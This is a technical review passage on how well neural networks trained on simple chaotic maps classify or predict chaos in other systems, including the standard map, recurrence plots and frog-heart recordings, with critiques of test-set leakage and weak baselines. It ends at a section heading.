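A network can sometimes predict behaviour that was missing from its training data. The small forecaster in *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* trained only on short Lorenz runs that head for a fixed point. On a grid of two parameters, it correctly predicted whether the orbit settles to a fixed point in 593 of 625 combinations. It also reproduced repeated switching between the wings in 362 of the 375 combinations where this occurs. In a second system, it trained only on orbits that spiral into the centre, yet it correctly predicted where a lasting cycle takes over at all nine parameter pairs tested.

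The forecaster had learned a rule for the next state, which holds whether or not the orbit settles, and it was tested only on the equation it was trained on. The classifier had learned only what regular and chaotic series look like, and the Lorenz x series contained nothing like a slow oscillation.

### Choosing z after seeing the target

Boullé and colleagues decided to train on z after seeing where the network trained on x failed. They could see this only because they had the correct labels for the target series. They would have had no computed labels for a target such as a heart.

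*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls tuning on the test data "not methodologically sound" and recommends that researchers openly mark any result obtained with it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts visual inspection of the target data as a leak of information too, "just in a less automated way". By this standard, 98.7% is the score of a network adapted to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, and 94.4% is the better guide to the score someone would get on a new system without first looking at its data.

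The damage this does depends on how the choice was made. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect on 2,047 data tables. Choosing among up to 19 versions of a model by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040 on average and inflated it on 92% of the tables. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) Roth attributes such gains partly to luck, which shrinks as the test set grows, and partly to real differences between the models, which remain at 100,000 rows. The tables are not time series, and Roth leaves open whether the figures carry over to other kinds of data.

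The gain from training on z is unlikely to be luck, since there were only three variables to choose from and accuracy in the slow interval rose by 40.8 points. The choice of z also followed from the diagnosis that slow oscillations were the problem. If that diagnosis were wrong, training on a variable that contains them need not have helped in that interval in particular, so the result is a fairly strong test of the coverage explanation.

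The result is weak as a forecast, because nothing in the Lorenz data alone shows that z is the better variable to train on. On another target, z might lack something that x or y would have supplied. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several target domains at once, because it is harder to fit a choice to many domains than to one, and its experiments support this. For the chaos classifiers, this would mean fixing z as the training variable and then testing on equations that played no part in the choice.

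Part of the diagnosis needs no labels, however, because the speed of an oscillation is visible in the raw series. A researcher with unlabelled heart recordings could compare their range of speeds with that of each candidate training set and pick the set that covers it. This still uses the target data, so it is adaptation to a known target. But a researcher can state the rule before seeing any score, and following it would have meant choosing z.

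## The standard map: new parameter values and new maps

The networks in the last two sections failed on kinds of behaviour that were missing from their training data. The standard map has periodic, quasi-periodic and chaotic orbits at a single parameter value, so several research groups have used it to train classifiers meant to work at other parameter values or on other maps.

### How the map behaves as K grows

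The standard map, also called the Chirikov map, describes a rotor that gets a kick at regular intervals:

p(n+1) = p(n) + (K/2π) · sin(2πx(n))

x(n+1) = x(n) + p(n+1)

Here x is the rotor's angle as a fraction of a turn, p is how far the rotor turns between kicks, and K is the strength of the kicks. Both equations are taken modulo 1, so whole turns are dropped.

If K is 0, p never changes and x advances by the same amount at every step, so every orbit is periodic or quasi-periodic. If K is above 0, the kick depends on the angle. It is zero at x = 1/2 and pushes the rotor back toward that point from either side. With K = 1, an orbit that starts at x = 0.6 and p = 0 has the angles 0.600, 0.506, 0.406, 0.395, 0.481, 0.586, 0.609, 0.532. It keeps swinging about 1/2 roughly once every six steps, like a pendulum about its lowest point. The kick is also zero at x = 0, but there it pushes nearby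 rotors away, as gravity pulls a pendulum away from upright.

On a plot of p against x, the orbits at K = 0 form horizontal lines. As K grows, some lines break up into chains of closed loops, called islands, surrounded by thin layers of chaos. The KAM (Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser) theorem guarantees that lines whose rotation is far enough from any simple fraction survive a small kick, though they bend. The last of these lines breaks at K = 0.971635, according to earlier work cited in *Determining the boundary of dynamical chaos in the generalized Chirikov map* (Chernyshov, Satanin and Shchur, 2025). Above this value, the chaotic layers join into one sea, which grows with K while the islands shrink. The centre of the island around x = 1/2 stays stable until K = 4.

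The map preserves area, so a small patch of starting points changes shape but keeps its size. Orbits therefore can't settle onto a cycle as they do on the logistic map, and whether an orbit is chaotic depends on where it starts as well as on K.

### Training on K from 1 to 2 and testing on K from 3 to 3.5

Lee and Flach (2020), in *Deep learning of chaos classification*, trained a convolutional network on orbits at eleven values of K between 1 and 2 and tested it at six values between 3 and 3.5. At every K, the orbits started from the same 51 × 51 grid. They labelled each orbit using its Lyapunov exponent over 300,000 steps, but gave the network at most 20 steps. The test values of K lie well outside the training range, but the inputs stay in the same range because x and p are always between 0 and 1.

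The table averages their results over the six test values.

| Steps given to the network | Chaotic orbits correct | Regular orbits correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| 10 | 84% | 93% | 88% |
| 2 | 89% | 95% | 92% |
| 1 | 78% | 100% | 89% |

A network that scores 89% on a single point must be using the point's position, because one point carries no information about motion. Position works here because the largest island always lies around x = 1/2 and p = 0. The island is smaller at K = 3 than at K = 1 to 2. A network that had learned the island's extent at the lower values would classify the regular points correctly but mistake some chaotic points just outside the smaller island for regular ones, which fits the last row. Longer inputs raise the score by at most seven percentage points over position alone. On a map with islands in other places, position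 would be a spurious cue.

This also weakens the comparison with the Lyapunov exponent. At K = 2.5, a network trained at that value reached 98% accuracy with about 30 steps, while the exponent needed about 10,000 steps for similar accuracy. But the exponent does not use position, and the network had been trained on data showing where this map's islands lie.

Most of the orbits the network misclassified were chaotic and started near the edge of an island. Such an orbit, called sticky, can follow the edge for a long time before it escapes into the chaotic sea. Over 20 steps it looks like its regular neighbours, but its label is based on 300,000 steps.

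Lee and Flach also varied the training values of K. In one test they used 4, 7, 16 or 31 values between 0.1 and 3.1, and in another they raised the top of the range in stages from 2 to 3.7. More values gave better accuracy at values of K not used in training, and a wider range improved the results on chaotic orbits. They report these results only as curves. Each value of K added its own orbits, so the training sets with more values were probably also larger, and the first test does not separate the effect of more values from the effect of more data.

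### Whether the direction of extrapolation matters

Chaos is stronger at K = 3–3.5 than at K = 1–2, which makes it easier to recognise in a short series. Lee and Flach use the approximation λ ≈ ln(0.7 + 0.42K) for the Lyapunov exponent in the chaotic sea. This formula lets us estimate how much a tiny gap between two orbits grows over the 20 steps the network receives.

| K | Lyapunov exponent | Growth of a tiny gap in 20 steps |
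|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 10 times |
| 2 | 0.43 | 5,600 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 700,000 times |
| 3.5 | 0.77 | 5.4 million times |

The training set therefore contained harder cases than the test set. Training only at K = 3 to 3.5 and testing at lower K would be more demanding, because the training data would include no chaos as slow as at K = 1, and some regions that were chaotic in training would contain islands in the test. The tabulated results include no such test, so they support extrapolation only to higher K.

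The Lorenz classifier of Barrio and colleagues gives better evidence that a classifier can work outside its training range, because the test region was mostly regular. They applied it to 250 values of each of the three parameters, up to σ = 800, r = 500 and b = 100, far beyond its two training lines. Only 12% of the 15.6 million combinations were chaotic, so always answering "regular" would score 88%. The network found 98.7% of the chaotic combinations, and 98.5% of the combinations it labelled chaotic were chaotic. The baseline therefore can't explain its performance over the region as a whole, though it might still explain much of the score of over 98% at r = 500 discussed earlier.

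Classifiers see both regular and chaotic orbits in training. Choi (2026), in *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks*, tested the harder case in which the training data contain almost no chaos. These networks simulate a system instead of labelling it. They learn its energy as a function of position, momentum and a control parameter, then use the laws of mechanics to compute the motion. In one family of systems, training used control values from 0.4 to 0.7, where regular orbits dominate, and the tests went up to 1.1, where there is a broad chaotic sea. Conventionally trained networks predicted motion that was too regular, even when Choi averaged 20 of them. A network with fixed random inner weights, in which only the last layer was fitted, followed the growth of the chaotic sea in all four families tested.

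All the networks in this comparison obeyed the same physical laws, so the difference came from how each one extrapolated the energy beyond the training values. This is another form of the problem described in the section on curves. The comparison also suggests that, at least for simulation, a network can extrapolate from regular to chaotic behaviour, depending on its design. None of these results shows that a classifier could do the same.

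### Two variants of the standard map

Hao, Xu and Zu, in *A Deep Learning Framework for Identifying Weakly Chaotic, Strongly Chaotic, Resonant* (2025), tested values both above and below the training range. Their system, the generalized kicked rotator, replaces the single sine in the kick with a sum of M sines:

K · [sin(2πx) + sin(4πx) + … + sin(2πMx)]

With M = 1 this is the standard map, except that K is smaller by a factor of 2π. The training set covered 50 pairs of K and M, with K between 0.005 and 0.3 and M from 2 to 6. The network sorted orbits into strongly chaotic, weakly chaotic, resonant (in an island chain) and non-resonant. The score of over 99% mentioned earlier comes from six new pairs in the same intervals. The network also did well on three pairs outside those intervals (K = 0.03 and M = 10, K = 0.5 and M = 3, and K = 0.001 and M = 3), but these results appear only in a figure.

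The two pairs with extreme values of K are weaker tests than they seem. With M = 3, the system is already mostly chaotic at K = 0.1, so at K = 0.5 a constant guess of "strongly chaotic" would probably score almost as well. At K = 0.001 most orbits are probably non-resonant. The pair with M = 10 is more informative because its K lies inside the training interval, so only the number of sines is new.

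A more serious doubt is that the network may have seen the labels. The paper describes its input as a scatter plot in which the orbit is "uniquely colored according to its pre-assigned class label". If the network received these colours, it could read the answer from them. This would explain why it scored 99.5% at K = 0.03 and M = 3 while four networks that received numbers scored between 82.5% and 91%. However, the network disagreed with a few labels and was right about some of them, which is evidence against this reading. A test with every orbit drawn in one colour would settle the question.

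Chernyshov and colleagues studied a variant with a second series of kicks, of strength Kα, that opposes the first. Their network classifies whole plots of the map rather than single orbits. Each pixel's colour gives the Lyapunov exponent for one starting point, so the network is given the exponents and only has to detect whether the last unbroken line has gone. Its 400 training pictures all came from the standard map or an equivalent form of it. When both kicks come at the same moment, they partly cancel, and the map is a standard map with strength K − Kα. For Kα = 0.2, the transition should therefore move from 0.97 to 1.17, and the network's transition shifted by about that amount. When the kicks come at different moments, the boundary has no such simple formula, and the paper gives no separately computed boundary to compare with the network's.

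### From the standard map to the logistic map and the Lorenz system

Lee and Flach also applied their network to the logistic map, with the parameter between 2.5 and 4. A version trained only on the standard map's p values scored 90%, and the version trained on x and p scored 84%. Always answering "regular" would score about 75% on this range, based on the chaotic share of Barrio and colleagues' data, so the network does transfer, but only modestly. Transfer from the standard map to the logistic map is also easier than the reverse, because the standard map has quasi-periodic orbits and the logistic map has none.

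The network at first labelled most series from the Lorenz system chaotic. Lee and Flach attribute this to the range of the inputs, since the standard map's values lie between 0 and 1 and the Lorenz values do not. Values outside the training range activate units regardless of what the series looks like. Accuracy rose sharply after they normalised the Lorenz series. The network did much better with two Lorenz variables than with one.

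However, their Lorenz test may reveal little about whether the network recognises chaos. They computed the orbits in steps of 0.001 time units. If the network received 20 successive steps, as the description suggests, its input covered 0.02 time units, or about 3% of one loop around a centre. Such a short piece contains hardly any chaotic behaviour, and the network may have relied on another difference between the series, such as whether the orbit had settled to a fixed point.

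### Why a pendulum might be enough

Saltas and Lukes-Gerakopoulos give a physical reason why a network trained on the standard map should work on other systems. They consider Hamiltonian systems, which lose no energy to friction, with two degrees of freedom. Four numbers describe the state of such a system. At a fixed energy, two numbers are enough to describe each point where the orbit crosses a chosen surface, and each crossing determines the next. The map from one crossing to the next, called a Poincaré map, preserves area as the standard map does.

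Chaos in these systems starts at resonances, where the ratio of the two frequencies is a fraction such as 1/3. Away from a resonance, the small pushes that each motion gives the other arrive at ever-changing phases and mostly cancel. At a resonance, they arrive at the same few phases each time and add up, causing a slow drift that follows the equation of a pendulum. Orbits close to the resonance swing back and forth, which produces the islands, and orbits further away go round. The boundary between the two corresponds to a pendulum that just reaches the upright position. The chaotic layer forms there because small disturbances determine whether the pendulum falls back or goes over.

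The standard map is a kicked pendulum, so it contains all these features. If the argument holds, a network that recognises islands and chaotic layers has learned something common to a large class of systems, unlike a network that relies on the repetition cue from the logistic map. Even then, a given network might not use these features and could rely on position as a shortcut instead.

### Three maps the network had not seen

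Saltas and Lukes-Gerakopoulos tested their network on Poincaré maps from three sources. The de Vogelaere map is a simple quadratic rule that turns each point (x, y) into a new point (X, Y):

X = g(x) − y and Y = x − g(X), where g(x) = Kx + x²

Another source is the motion of a small body around a rotating compact object that differs slightly from a Kerr black hole, general relativity's standard description of a rotating black hole. The system's map has no formula, so the orbits come from numerical simulation.

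The web map describes an oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, that receives periodic kicks. It is the harder test in principle because the KAM theorem does not apply. The theorem requires the frequency to vary between orbits, as in the standard map at K = 0, where orbits with different p rotate at different speeds and only a few are resonant. A mass on a spring has the same frequency at every amplitude. If the kicks come four times per oscillation, every orbit of the unkicked oscillator returns to its start after four steps, so all of them are resonant. With the kicks, chaotic orbits spread along a web of channels that the standard map does not have.

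| Test map | Orbits | Network used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vogelaere map | 800 | average of ten | 85% |
| De Vogelaere map | 800 | best of ten | 95% |
| Web map | 200 | the same best network | 91% |
| Compact object | 22 | the same best network | 90% |

The classes were equal in size on the first two maps, so a constant guess would score 50% there. The 95% is a biased estimate of transfer because the team picked this network for its score on the de Vogelaere orbits. The ten networks had a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of ten draws from a bell curve with that spread would score about 94% on average. Someone who trained one network and had no labels for the target should expect about 85%.

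The network was chosen without using the web map or the compact object, so its scores on them are more trustworthy, though they apply only to this one network. The team does not report scores for the other nine. The 91% accuracy on 200 web map orbits has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the network evidently works there even though the KAM theorem does not apply. For the compact object, 90% of 22 orbits is about 20 correct answers, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

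The network made errors similar to those of Lee and Flach's network, and sticky chaotic orbits were again among the causes. Some regular orbits also contained dense clusters of points that resembled a chaotic layer.

This network uses batch normalisation and still transfers, so the layer does not always prevent transfer. But the comparison with the networks of Boullé and colleagues is loose, because here the layer comes only after the fully connected layers, not after every convolution. The team also rescaled each test set by its own mean and standard deviation, which reduces the mismatch that stored statistics can cause. They report similar results with the training set's values.

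### The choice of orbits and the use of augmentation

Saltas and Lukes-Gerakopoulos say that transfer depended on which orbits they included. They generated 1,000 regular orbits, half of them quasi-periodic curves and half island chains, and 1,000 chaotic orbits, half from thin layers between regular curves and half from the open chaotic sea. Choosing starting points at random at large K would have produced mostly orbits from the sea.

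They call data augmentation equally important. This means training on altered copies of the data that keep their labels. They added a little random noise to each point and rotated, shifted and slanted the network's input. They do not report the score without augmentation or with a different mix of orbits, so the size of either effect is unknown.

The team arranged the 900 coordinates of each 450-point orbit into a 30 × 30 grid, with one coordinate in each cell. Rotating the grid moves the coordinates to other rows and columns, which probably stops the network from relying on particular values at particular places, but it does not rotate the orbit itself. Rotation would be easier to justify if the input were a plot of the orbit, because turning the axes changes neither the motion nor whether it is chaotic.

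Peano (2026), in *Poincaré Vision Transformer, a foundational model to analyze Poincaré maps*, derives the augmentation from the dynamics. For each map, Peano stored 400 orbits of 2,500 steps. At every training step, the program drew a new picture from a random subset of these orbits over a random stretch of time. The chaotic parts of a map don't depend on which orbits are drawn, so every picture of a map has the same correct answer. A single map yields more than 10^120 different pictures.

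### Fifty thousand maps instead of one

Peano's network, too, was trained on about 50,000 random area-preserving maps instead of a single map. It receives a plot in which each orbit has its own colour, and it marks the regular regions, grouping islands that the same orbits visit.

One version of the network was pretrained to predict, from 200 to 500 steps of each orbit, what the plot would look like after 2,500 steps. On a related task, labelling each region by the number of islands in its chain, this version and one without pretraining fitted the training maps about equally well. On new random maps, the average overlap with the correct regions, counting every chain length equally, was 0.45 with pretraining and 0.27 without.

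The network then received, with its weights unchanged, plots from four physical systems: a driven oscillator, a double pendulum, the Hénon–Heiles system (a model of a star's motion in a galaxy) and a satellite moving near the Earth and Moon. In three of them, orbits can reach only part of the plot, and the reachable regions have shapes that never occurred in training. Peano rescaled each plot to fit the network's square input.

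Computing the correct labels for one Hénon–Heiles plot would take about eight hours on a laptop, so Peano launched test orbits from each predicted region and checked whether they moved as the prediction implied. Of the 60 testable regions, 42 passed. This test is stricter than a choice between two labels, so the 70% pass rate is not directly comparable to the 85% of Saltas and Lukes-Gerakopoulos. Nearly all the failures involved small or thin islands, some no wider than a pixel. In one case the network merged two interleaved chains of four islands into a chain of eight, because only the colours of the orbits distinguished them.

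## Time series turned into pictures before classification

Peano's network received a plot of the motion instead of a list of numbers. A group at the University of Zaragoza, some of whom built the logistic-map classifiers of Barrio and colleagues, did the same with ordinary time series. Mayora Cebollero's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Techniques in Dynamical Systems* (2025), includes the group's preprint on the method. The team trained an image network on the logistic map alone, and the network then correctly classified 97% to 98.5% of series from the sine-circle map and about 97.7% from the Hénon map. The best network of Boullé and colleagues had scored 89.8% on the sine-circle map, though over a different range of parameters.

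### A recurrence plot worked by hand

A recurrence plot marks every pair of moments at which a system was in nearly the same state. For a series of N values it is an N × N grid, with

R(i, j) = 1 if |x(i) − x(j)| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

In *Parameter Inference in Non-linear Dynamical Systems via Recurrence Plots and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lober, Palmero and Rodrigues (2025) sort the distances between all pairs of values and mark a fixed share of the pairs, starting with the closest. The threshold ε is the longest marked distance. For example, the first eight values of the chaotic logistic orbit at μ = 3.8 are 0.950, 0.181, 0.562, 0.935, 0.230, 0.673, 0.837 and 0.519, which form 28 pairs. If the share is a fifth, five pairs get a mark. The five shortest distances are 0.015 (values 1 and 4), 0.043 (3 and 8), 0.049 (2 and 5), 0.098 (4 and 7) and 0.111 (3 and 6), so ε is 0.111.

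| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · |
| **2** | · | 1 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · |
| **3** | · | · | 1 | · | · | 1 | · | 1 |
| **4** | 1 | · | · | 1 | · | · | 1 | · |
| **5** | · | 1 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · |
| **6** | · | · | 1 | · | · | 1 | · | · |
| **7** | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | 1 | · |
| **8** | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | 1 |

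The main diagonal is always full because every value equals itself. A parallel line of four marks lies three steps away because the orbit nearly repeats every three steps. The line breaks off at values 5 and 8, which are 0.289 apart. Chaotic orbits typically give short lines like this one because stretches of the orbit that start close together move apart. An orbit that repeated exactly every three steps would fill the whole line.

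Lober and colleagues point out that periodic orbits can look unfamiliar when a fixed share of pairs is marked, because the plot fills up until it reaches that share. For example, eight values of the cycle at μ = 3.5 contain four pairs at distance zero, one short of the quota. The next smallest distance is 0.048, between 0.875 and 0.827, and four pairs tie at it, so the plot has eight marked pairs.

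### Transition fields and angular fields

*Imaging Time-Series to Improve Classification and Imputation* (Wang and Oates, 2015) is the source of the other two encodings. The first step in building a Markov transition field is to sort the values into Q bins that hold equal numbers of values. With two bins, the eight values above become high, low, low, high, low, high, high, low. The next step is to count which bin follows which. A high value is followed by a low one three times out of four, and a low value by a high one two times out of three. The cell in row i and column j holds the probability of moving, in one step, from the bin of x(i) to the bin of x(j). Cell (1, 2) is 0.75 (high to low) and cell (1, 4) is 0.25 (high to high).

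A Gramian angular field min-max normalises the series and turns each normalised value x into an angle, φ = arccos(x). The cell in row i and column j holds cos(φ(i) + φ(j)). In the example, the first three values become 1, 0 and 0.495, with angles of 0°, 90° and 60.3°. Cell (1, 2) is cos 90° = 0 and cell (3, 3) is cos 120.6° = −0.51. The cells on the main diagonal equal 2x² − 1, so the normalised series can be recovered from the picture. Wang and Oates used this property to fill in missing values. They found it very hard to recover even a rough version of the series from a transition field.

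### What each picture ignores

Suppose a biologist records the same orbit as a number of animals instead of a share of the largest possible population, 2,000. Every distance becomes 2,000 times longer. The shortest is then about 30, so a recurrence plot with ε still at 0.111 would be empty except for the main diagonal. A threshold based on the ranking of the distances would still mark the same five pairs. Adding a constant to every value does not change the distances.

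Some transformations, such as cubing every value, keep the order of the values but change their proportions. Cubing removes the mark for values 4 and 7 from the recurrence plot and adds one for values 5 and 8. The transition field stays the same because cubing moves no value into another bin.

| Encoding | Changes to the values that leave the picture the same | What the picture retains |
|---|---|---|
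| Gramian angular field | adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number | order and proportions of all values |
| Recurrence plot, fixed share of pairs | the same, and turning the series upside down | which pairs of values are closest |
| Markov transition field | any transformation that preserves or reverses the order | which ranks tend to follow which |

Encoding a time series as a picture removes some spurious cues, because a network cannot rely on a property that the picture leaves out. Each picture is computed only from its own series, whereas batch normalisation applies means and variances stored from the training data.

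Like min-max normalisation, fixing the share of marked pairs removes cues that might have helped. *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026) recommends a fixed share for data that differ a lot in amplitude, but describes a constant threshold as the more common choice because the share of marked pairs then becomes a measurement. Rescaling can also magnify noise. If a series is constant apart from tiny errors in the sixth decimal place, the errors fill the whole picture.

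A recurrence plot of the logistic map can lose information about the parameter μ. Once an orbit has settled into a cycle of two values, half of all pairs of points are at distance zero, and the plot is the same chequerboard for every μ between 3 and 3.449. That is ideal for a classifier that separates regular from chaotic orbits, since all these orbits are regular. But Lober and colleagues trained networks to estimate μ from such plots, and 98% of the estimates in this range were within 0.1 of the true value. The information must have come from the transient, which the plots included because each series began at the starting point.

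None of the three encodings removes differences in speed. If an oscillation takes twice as long, the lines in its recurrence plot are twice as far apart. A network trained on pictures of the Lorenz variable x could therefore still fail on the slow oscillations of the flame-front equation.

### Scores on the sine-circle and Hénon maps

The Zaragoza group first used simple rules to separate out two kinds of orbit. A series counted as escaping to infinity if its last value exceeded 10,000, and as constant if successive values among the last 80 differed by less than 0.001. The group then averaged every four successive values, which shortened each series from 896 values to 224, and turned the result into a 224 × 224 picture. They used eight bins for the transition fields and set the threshold for the recurrence plots at the "0.1-th percentile". This probably means 10% of the pairs, because 0.1%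 would be fewer cells than the main diagonal contains.

The team trained AlexNet, a 2012 image network with five convolutional layers and no batch normalisation, on pictures of 2,000 regular and 2,000 chaotic logistic series. They trained it ten times for each encoding, with different random starting weights each time. On logistic series from a new starting point, the average scores were between 98.5% and 99.1%.

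They then computed a million series from each target map. On the sine-circle map, they varied Ω from 0 to 1 and the strength of the sine term, which they call K instead of μ, from 1.25 to 5. The Hénon map has two variables:

x(n+1) = 1 + y(n) − a · x(n)²

y(n+1) = b · x(n)

The network received only x, for a between 1.4 and 1.7 and b between 0.05 and 0.25.

| Target map | Encoding | Regular correct | Chaotic correct | Overall | Always "chaotic" |
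|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine-circle | Gramian angular field | 99.2% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 62% |
| Sine-circle | Markov transition field | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 62% |
| Sine-circle | Recurrence plot | 99.98% | 97.1% | 98.2% | 62% |
| Hénon | Gramian angular field | 95.8% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 80% |
| Hénon | Markov transition field | 98.5% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 80% |
| Hénon | Recurrence plot | 99.5% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 80% |

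The last column is calculated from the class scores, which determine the share of each class. The same calculation shows that the scores exclude constant orbits, because it gives a chaotic share of 37% on the logistic map, and the share would be 9% if constant orbits were included. The constant orbits, which are easy to classify, therefore did not inflate the results.

The two rules limit the method because their tolerances are fixed numbers, so their results depend on the units and on how often values are recorded. The pictures were meant to make both matter less. A slow oscillation recorded at very short intervals would count as constant and never reach the network.

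The angular field retains the most detail, and it did slightly better than the other two on new logistic series but worse on the sine-circle map. It also missed most of the small islands of regular behaviour inside the chaotic region of the Hénon map. Wang and Oates found the opposite order, with higher error rates for transition fields, on 20 standard data sets where training and test series came from the same source. Detail that helps on the source system may help little on another. The Zaragoza results support this idea only weakly, because the overall differences are only about a point.

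The team did not train a network on the same averaged series without turning them into pictures, so the experiment does not show that the pictures caused the transfer. A network using the angular field, which contains the same information as the min-max normalised series, still scored 97% on the sine-circle map. Much of the success may therefore come from the normalisation, the averaging or the choice of test orbits.

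Lober and colleagues compared a network given recurrence plots with a similar one given the raw values, though they tested both on new series from the logistic map itself. Each network had to identify which of five ranges μ fell in. The F1 scores were 0.988 with plots and 0.962 without. Most of the difference came from the narrow range with cycles of eight or more values, where the scores were 0.952 and 0.382 on about two dozen test series each. When the researchers trained only on μ between 3.56 and 4, the network given raw values did as well as the one given plots (0.989 against 0.985).

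### Kinds of orbit missing from the tests

The test on the sine-circle map began at K = 1.25, which excluded the range below 1, where quasi-periodic orbits are common and chaos cannot occur. *Routes to chaos, universality and glass formation* reports that at K = 1 the orbits are already periodic for all Ω apart from an exceptional set. The test therefore included practically none of the quasi-periodic orbits that networks mistake for chaos when given the raw series.

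This makes the advantage over earlier networks smaller. Corbetta and de Jong's network scored 82% on the sine-circle map, but about 91% if the quasi-periodic orbits are left out. With those orbits excluded, the picture networks cut the error rate from about 9% to between 1.5% and 3%. That is still a clear improvement, although the two tests also differ in their values of Ω and their treatment of constant orbits. A picture network that got 98% of the other orbits right but all the quasi-periodic ones wrong would score about 88% on Corbetta and de Jong's data.

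The Hénon map has no quasi-periodic orbits in the tested range either. Such an orbit traces out one closed curve, or several that it visits in turn. After enough steps, the map would carry each curve onto itself, leaving the area inside unchanged. The Hénon map can't do this because it multiplies every area by b at each step, and b was at most 0.25.

The Hénon map is also a close relative of the logistic map. Each y is b times the previous x, so the two equations combine into

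x(n+1) = 1 − a · x(n)² + b · x(n−1)

If b is zero, the Hénon map is the logistic map on another scale. If w follows the logistic map, then x = 4(w − 1/2)/(μ − 2) follows the Hénon equation with a = μ(μ − 2)/4. The tested values of a correspond to μ between 3.57 and 3.79, just above the onset of chaos. Because the conversion only stretches and shifts the values, all three pictures of a Hénon orbit with b = 0 are identical to pictures of a logistic orbit. The tested values of b add a fairly small term. The scores of nearly 98% show that the networks still classify well with that term added, which is a much weaker result than transfer to an unrelated system.

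### Averaging every four values

The averaging step may have given the network an easy cue. At μ = 3.5 the orbit cycles through 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501, and any four consecutive values average 0.6465, so the averaged series is constant. A cycle of two values also becomes constant. The team applied its rule for constant series before averaging, so these orbits pass it. Their recurrence plots are then completely filled, and their angular fields are undefined because min-max normalisation fails on a constant series. The preprint gives no rule for this case.

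Most of the regular orbits in the logistic map are of this kind. On Lober and colleagues' list of ranges, cycles of two and four values cover μ from 3 to 3.544, a length of 0.544 out of about 0.63 for all regular orbits that are not constant. About 86% of these orbits would therefore become constant, counted before near-duplicates are removed. No chaotic orbit would become constant, so a network could get most of its regular training examples right by checking whether the picture is uniform.

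This is an inference, since the team does not report accuracy by period. If the network did use the cue, the cue would be valid, because a series whose averages never change is almost certainly regular in any system. But it would miss some regular series, because a cycle of three values keeps its period after averaging and a cycle of eight becomes a cycle of two. The network needs something else to recognize those.

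The recurrence-plot and transition-field networks evidently relied on something else, because they correctly outlined small regular islands within the chaotic regions of both target maps, and such islands usually contain cycles of other lengths. The simplest check would be to skip the averaging and use the last 224 values of each series, which gives pictures of the same size.

### Seven classes learned from several systems

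In a recurrence plot, a quasi-periodic orbit gives unbroken diagonal lines at unequal spacings. On the sine-circle map at K = 0 and Ω = 0.6067, points a given number of steps apart always differ by the same amount, so each line parallel to the main diagonal is either unbroken or empty. If points within 0.05 of a turn count as close, the first unbroken lines are 5, 23, 28 and 33 steps from the main diagonal. A periodic orbit also gives unbroken lines, but they are equally spaced, and a chaotic orbit gives broken ones. Data from the logistic map contain both of these patterns but no unbroken lines at unequal spacings, so training on them does not determine how a network will label a quasi-periodic plot.

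Mohan and colleagues included this pattern in training. They used seven classes (periodic, quasi-periodic, chaotic, hyperchaotic and three kinds of noise), with 600 recurrence plots per class in the training set. The non-noise classes came from four systems: the Lorenz equations, two four-variable systems and a model of a generator circuit. Two of the four supplied the quasi-periodic examples. They marked 5% of the pairs in every plot.

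They also compared states instead of single values. A sine wave passes 0.5 once on the way up and once on the way down, and a plot of single values marks these two moments as the same. Pairing each value with the one a quarter of a wave later gives (0.5, 0.87) on the way up and (0.5, −0.87) on the way down, which are far apart. This technique, delay embedding, can use more than two values per state. The network scored 92.6% with it and 71.5% without it. The Zaragoza group did not need embedding for the logistic and sine-circle maps, where one value determines the next.

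Embedding makes the choice of threshold more important. Krämer, Donner and colleagues (2018) showed in *Dimension-scalable recurrence threshold estimation* that as states include more values, the distances between them grow and the relative spread of those distances shrinks. If ε is a fixed percentage of the largest distance, the plot can be almost empty. They therefore recommend marking a fixed share of pairs, which keeps the density the same however many values each state includes. Mohan and colleagues found that their results on measured data did not differ considerably when they marked 3% or 7% of the pairs.

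In the final test, on the training systems at new parameter values, the network scored 96.9%. Of its 22 errors in 700 plots, 16 were chaotic series that it labelled hyperchaotic. The team also shuffled the order in time of the values in the non-noise series. The network labelled the shuffled series as noise with a probability of 99%, so it relies on that order.

There is less evidence on new systems. The network's perfect score on the three unseen simulated systems comes from ten series per system that differed only in their starting points. The measured data were eight series labelled in earlier studies: three excerpts from one recording of a chaotic electronic circuit, two X-ray signals from a black hole and the brightness of three variable stars. The network classified all eight correctly, while two standard image networks that had scored 90% and 87% on the training systems got five and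 four right. Neither the unseen simulated systems nor the measured data included quasi-periodic series, so the network's score of 96 out of 100 on that class applies only to systems it was trained on.

The average and amplitude of a measured signal can also drift during recording. When Mohan and colleagues added a gradual drift in both, accuracy on the non-noise classes fell steadily as the drift grew. Marking a fixed share of pairs corrects only for a scale and shift that stay constant over the whole series. When either changes along the series, the same state has different values at different times, and the plot no longer marks its return.

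## A logistic-map classifier applied to frog hearts

Boullé and colleagues hoped that networks trained on equations could classify signals that have no known equation, such as heartbeats. Mayora-Cebollero, Fenton and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Learning for analyzing chaotic dynamics in biological time series*, using electrical recordings from two frog hearts. They trained ten networks on the logistic map, chose one using a simple equation for a heart cell, and applied that network to the recordings. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 69 of 76 recordings.

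### Ten networks that score alike

The ten networks are recurrent and tiny, with fewer than 300 weights each. They have the same design and were trained on the same 4,000 logistic series, so they differ only in their random starting weights. Each scored above 95% on the logistic map.

Barrio and colleagues trained ten networks of this design. Their average test score was 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, or about six of the 2,000 test series. A score based on 2,000 series varies by about as much by chance, depending on which series are in the test, so the logistic-map scores give almost no basis for preferring one network to another.

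### The heart-cell equation

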